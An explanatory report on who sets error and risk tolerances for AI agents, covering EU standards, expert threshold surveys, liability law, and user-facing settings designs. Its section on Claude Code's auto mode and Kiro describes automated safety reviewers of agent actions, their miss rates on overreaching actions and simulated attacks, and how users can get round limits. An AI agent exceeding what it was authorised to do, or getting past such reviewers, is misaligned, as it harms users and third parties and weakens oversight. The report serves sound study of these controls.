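In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of precautions, and a revised version excluded economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices said they were unsure when to stop reducing risk. The revision also encouraged companies to hide how they weighed costs, as some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

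In practice, manufacturers could satisfy the rule by showing they had followed the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino worry that for AI this will mean whatever large technology companies do. They point to Google, which announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it would accept from AI because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. They also doubt that standards bodies, whose members mostly come from industry and have little experience with human rights, should decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

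Their remedy is to judge precautions by reasonableness, as courts do in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much it reduces the activity's usefulness. We could prevent most road deaths with a speed limit of five kilometres an hour, but cars would then be of little use. They would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution to keep companies from using costs as an excuse, and they suggest ALARP as a compromise. They also want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is reasonable.

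The final law adopted only part of this. It covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and requires measures that are "appropriate and targeted". The European Parliament had also wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant, but the final text contains neither phrase. The phrase "technically feasible" also doesn't mention cost. The law leaves out a test for acceptable risk, and scholars are still proposing one. A later article, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" using precaution, proportionality and ALARP.

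None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The first of these standards, on quality management, received official recognition in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

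The risk management standard is still a draft. The German consultation on it ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets the standards bodies skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation result is positive, in which case comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version. If they use this procedure here, an objection to letting providers choose their own limits could come too late to affect the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, calls for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

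### Limits for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

Under the code, providers decide how much of this systemic risk is acceptable, and must explain and justify their criteria. They define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and describe the safeguards for each tier. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If they find the risk unacceptable, they may not release the model until they have reduced it. They report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can question it but does not choose the tiers.

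The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must also assign four roles inside the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These roles may help stop a product team from quietly loosening a limit before a launch, but the people who fill them still answer to the company.

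Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable. Much of the harm from an advanced model would fall on people who neither use nor make it, so a company has too little incentive to prevent that harm. A regulator has better incentives and more legitimacy. Companies already make this decision implicitly when they release a model. If the release makes it 0.01% more likely that someone will obtain a biological weapon, the company has accepted that increase for everyone.

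Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, such as aviation's one in a billion. A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model may be able to do before it needs more safeguards. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly and stops a company from deciding after the fact that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, and a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

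This difficulty is smaller for an everyday assistant, because a developer can count how many of a million emails went to the wrong person, while there is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. A regulator could therefore set a numerical limit for common, minor errors long before it could set one for catastrophes, although catastrophes have received more attention.

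Experts mostly reject letting companies decide alone. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by an Oxford research centre.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
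| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54). They also favoured the three bands of HSE's framework, with an upper limit (+1.25), a level below which no further safeguards are needed (+0.91), and ALARP in between (+0.90). Their average score was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar a model from release, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates.

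The experts were less enthusiastic about asking the public, rating its input at 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academics and 1.04 for the people most affected. Some said that lay people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. The FDA's survey shows one way to address this objection, because patients judged only what the outcomes were worth to them and left the engineering to specialists. The experts' ranking may partly reflect who answered, since about a quarter of the respondents were academics. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable, and their survey concerned advanced AI systems in general, not the settings of a personal assistant.

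In the United States, proposals in Congress would give government more say over how much AI risk is tolerable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which was law in early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge danger without them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, much as the FDA approves a device. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These proposals concern which models may exist or reach the market, so companies would probably still decide how often an approved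 model should ask its user before acting.

### Who pays for the errors

Liability law influences error tolerances but doesn't set them. A developer that has to compensate people for its agent's mistakes has a financial reason to consider their losses when it chooses a threshold. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

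Proving a defect in an AI system is hard for an outsider, so the directive shifts some of that burden to the manufacturer. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to escape liability.

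However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A user may have a claim if a defect makes the assistant delete their only copies of family photographs. A purely financial loss, such as £50 spent on the wrong item, doesn't qualify. Neither does a breach of privacy on its own, so the client whose contract goes to the wrong Anna would have to rely on data protection law or national rules on negligence. An employer that loses business records would have to rely on its contract with the developer. The directive therefore leaves users or third parties to bear the losses from many of an assistant's most likely errors.

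A user's settings could also affect a claim, because courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A developer might argue that someone who turned off approval prompts for deletions contributed to the loss of their photographs. The user could reply that the developer offered the setting, knew that many people would choose it, and could have kept deleted files for 30 days.

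## How can users express a tolerance without choosing a percentage?

A user's settings may affect who bears the loss from an error, so a settings page should contain questions the user can answer. Many people misinterpret "99.9%", but most can say which mistakes would bother them and how much interruption they would accept. Six designs let users express a tolerance without choosing a percentage.

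| Design | What the user supplies | What someone else supplies | Tested with lay users? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost question | How many questions one error is worth | Accurate chances of error | Not with an agent | Answers may depend on wording |
| Preview | A choice between forecast results | The forecasts | For medical decisions, not agent settings | Rare harms barely show up |
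| Learned permissions | Past decisions | A prediction model and its confidence cut-off | In imagined scenarios | Copies users' mistakes |
| Risk type | One rating from 0 to 10 | What the agent does for each type | The rating only | Ignores what errors cost |
| Automatic reviewer | Little or nothing | The rules and the tolerance | In one simulated day | Hides the tolerance |
| Bounded setting | A position within limits | The limits | With insulin pumps, not agents | Limits may not suit everyone |

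### Asking what an error is worth

Suppose the assistant asks, "How many questions a day would you accept to avoid one wrong purchase a month?" and the user says two. That is about 60 questions a month, so the user treats a wrong purchase as 60 times as bad as a question. Under the cost rule, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1 in 60 (1.7%), which is a confidence threshold of 98.3%.

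This calculation assumes that two questions a day is the most the user would accept, that all wrong purchases are equally bad, and that the user cares only about the average result. It also assumes that the assistant's confidence is well calibrated and that the user answers its questions correctly.

The user will face fewer than two questions a day. Suppose the assistant makes 20 purchases a month and is 99.5% sure of 12, 97% sure of five and 80% sure of three. It asks the user about the last eight and prevents an average of 0.75 wrong purchases a month, or one for about every 11 questions. The settings page should explain that the answer is an upper limit, because people might otherwise give a low number to avoid being pestered.

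The wording of the question could also matter. "Two a day" and "60 a month" are the same amount, but 60 sounds like more. Someone who would say "two" to the daily question might say "ten" to a monthly one, which would lower the threshold to 90%.

A developer could instead offer pairs of options and see where the user switches from the safe one to the risky one. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a traveller chooses between two flights. One has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The other has a 40% chance of taking eight hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a preference for the first suggests caution. But long lists of such pairs tire people, and the order can influence their answers.

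The time lost to checking and mistakes can be measured without asking the user. *When Should Users Check?* describes an agent that pauses for confirmation at the points that minimise the expected time spent checking its work, finding mistakes, correcting them and redoing steps. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment didn't compare this method with a setting that people chose themselves. Time is also a poor measure of how serious a mistake is when nobody can undo it, such as a message sent to the wrong person.

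### Showing what each setting would do

A preview lets the user choose between results. This table shows them for the same 20 purchases a month, assuming the user catches every mistake the assistant asks about.

| The assistant asks about | Questions a year | Wrong purchases a year | Extra questions per extra error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9.7 | |
| Only its least certain purchases | 36 | 2.5 | 5 |
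| Anything slightly doubtful | 96 | 0.7 | 33 |
| Every purchase | 240 | 0 | 200 |

A user who would answer up to 60 questions to prevent one error should choose the third row, since the fourth requires 200 questions for each further error prevented. If the user states that limit and then picks a different row, the assistant can point out the mismatch and let them reconsider.

Examples would help users picture what each row means. The page could use the user's last month of shopping to show that, under the second setting, the assistant would have bought the usual coffee without asking but would have checked before replacing a sold-out pair of shoes with another brand.

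The forecasts depend on records that a new user doesn't have, so at first the developer would have to use averages from other users' records. Previews also work badly for rare disasters. If the assistant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deleting something irreplaceable this year, every row will show roughly zero.

A clear preview could also make users more confident without improving their choices. The redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did this, although it showed the agent's work on a task rather than the effects of a setting.

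### Learning from past decisions

An assistant could also watch what its user allows and predict the next decision. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with permissions to share data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 US adults online and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about requests such as sharing passport details with a travel-booking service. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it.

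The prediction model has two parts. A language model reads the person's earlier decisions and some facts about them, such as their age range and attitude to privacy. The other part finds people who made similar decisions and suggests what they chose. Together, the two parts predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

In the test data, people allowed 69% of requests, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any past decisions from the user, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than that program. It scored 77.7% when given the user's decisions from one to four tasks.

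For 1,000 requests with the same mix, the published error rates imply that the model would allow about 47 against the user's wishes and wrongly refuse about 103. If it decided only when it was most confident, it would handle 259 requests, get about 15 wrong and ask the user about the other 741. Someone still has to set an error tolerance by choosing that confidence cut-off. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could vary by user or by area of life.

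The model did worst on some of the most sensitive data. It predicted 59% of decisions about payment details correctly, and refused 87.5% of the payment requests that people would have allowed. Its accuracy also varied between people. It made no mistakes for 12.7% of them, but averaged 70% accuracy for the 20% of people whose decisions it predicted worst.

A larger gap in these results is that the researchers trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, although participants chose one of the two "ask me next time" answers about 55% of the time. The model therefore didn't learn to predict when people want to be asked, which is the decision an error tolerance is meant to settle.

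A model that perfectly predicted users' decisions would also repeat their mistakes, including sharing more data than a task needs. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and only 3% of participants never shared more than necessary.

### Sorting users into a few types

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a simpler starting point. The user rates their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the developer assigns the user to one of five types. In one example, a travel agent would get the most cautious type to the airport six hours before an international flight, the middle type three hours before, and the boldest type one hour before. The agent then adjusts separately for each area of life. If a user keeps choosing tight connections, it takes more risk with travel but not with investments.

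They chose this design after comparing ways to measure people's attitudes to risk:

- **Self-report** is easy to collect. People remember specific events badly and like to present themselves well, but a general question works better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's stated willingness to take risks predicted how they behaved in experiments with real payoffs.
- **Observed behaviour** is closest to what the agent will do for the user. However, the records may omit the alternatives the user considered, and software can read a preference into a choice that the user barely thought about.
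- **Hypothetical choices**, such as imaginary lotteries, are the method they advise against. Besides giving inconsistent results, these choices lead people to underestimate how cautious they would be with large sums of real money.

The German survey also shows why one type can't cover everything. Attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and money, correlated at about 0.5, so someone who is bold in one area is only somewhat more likely to be bold in another.

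The assistant also can't tell from a rating of 3 whether a wrong purchase is worse than ten questions. The rating is more useful for adjusting the answer to a cost question. For the cautious user described earlier, it would roughly halve the 1.7% tolerance for purchases. Nobody seems to have tested the five types with people who use an agent.

### Letting an automatic reviewer decide

Claude Code's auto mode makes most decisions for the user. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review, while a second model reviews riskier actions such as shell commands. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them.

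| Type of error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Wrongly allowed, out of 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Wrongly allowed, out of 1,000 simulated data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

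Later tests gave different rates because they used different actions. In the August 2026 experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic then improved the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, reducing the share of a set of artificial attacks that it missed from 12% to 7%. Auto mode is probably safer than prompts for typical users who approve nearly everything, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

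The developer sets the error tolerance by choosing how strict the reviewer is. Suppose 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones reach the reviewer. Adding the second check avoids about 810 wrongful blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. The second check is worthwhile only if a dangerous action is less than about 800 times as bad as a wrongful block. A wrongful block often does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Anthropic decides how to weigh the two errors. Users can list trusted services, forbidden actions and exceptions, but they don't set this balance directly.

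"Approve for me", the reviewer in Amazon's Kiro, applies the user's rules first. It then runs the remaining actions that it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. Giri and Raina report that, of the actions it reviewed in a week of internal use, it handled about 97% without asking, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. They don't publish how often it wrongly allowed or blocked an action, so the 97% could come from good judgement or from allowing too much.

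These figures come from coding. Asking users only about doubtful cases saves time, but it protects them only if they judge those cases well. The lay users in Yan's experiment approved 46% of the overreach that the reviewer passed on to them.

### Limits on what the user can change

A developer or regulator can let users adjust a setting within limits that depend on the possible harm. For example, an assistant might let its user choose any tolerance for calendar entries and up to 2% for purchases, but always ask before it sends a contract to a new address. It might be allowed to delete files without asking only if it moves them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days.

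*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach. Ordinary browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while payments, deletions and messages to other people generally need a preview or approval. The agent should also prefer reversible steps, such as writing a draft before sending a message. Pochampally and colleagues sketch a screen that labels an action as irreversible, visible to others or done in the user's name, and lets the user decide how freely the agent may take it. They haven't tested whether it helps.

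Claude Code has some limits of this kind, but users can get around several of them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically, including commands that would delete critical folders, but users can turn off the prompt for those deletions in the most permissive mode. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, but users can switch modes or run the command themselves. These workarounds may be acceptable when only the user's own files are at risk, but a limit that protects other people has to hold in every mode.

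Fixed limits can also be wrong for some users, as when an insulin pump doesn't allow a target that would suit a particular patient. Software also has to identify which limit applies to each action, and the language model that sorted tools for Yan sometimes failed to do this.

### An experiment to compare the designs

No study has compared these designs. A researcher could randomly assign people without a software background to seven groups, all using the same assistant. One group would choose a percentage, as a baseline. Five would each use one of the other designs: the cost question, the preview, learned permissions, risk types or an automatic reviewer. The seventh would use the preview with fixed limits on irreversible actions and messages to others, and comparing it with the preview-only group would show what the limits add.

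In the first week, the assistant would ask all participants about every action, to collect the records needed for previews and learned permissions. Participants would then use their group's design for three weeks and could change their settings at any time. They would spend a small real budget and send messages to people working for the researcher. Some of the assistant's proposals would be deliberately wrong. If the assistant or user let a harmful one through, the software would stop it but still count it as an error.

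The researcher would measure three results:

- **Errors:** wrong or unauthorised actions that went ahead, including those the user approved, with harm to other people counted separately.
- **Questions:** how many the assistant asked, how many were needless, and how long users spent on them and on setting up.
- **Regret:** for a sample of actions, whether users wished the assistant had asked, or wished it hadn't bothered them.

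Pochampally and colleagues call the first kind of regret delegation regret and suggest testing whether it fades with experience. Measuring the second kind as well would stop a design from looking good just because it asks all the time.

Combining errors and questions into one score requires a weight for each. If the researcher took those weights from the cost question, the group that answered it would have an unfair advantage, because the same weights set its thresholds. It would be fairer to report errors and questions separately, then show every group the errors and questions from several real months at the end and ask which month they would rather have had.

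With about 35 people in each of two groups, Yan could estimate the difference in blocked overreach only to within 12 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take about 140 people per group, or nearly 1,000 in the whole experiment.
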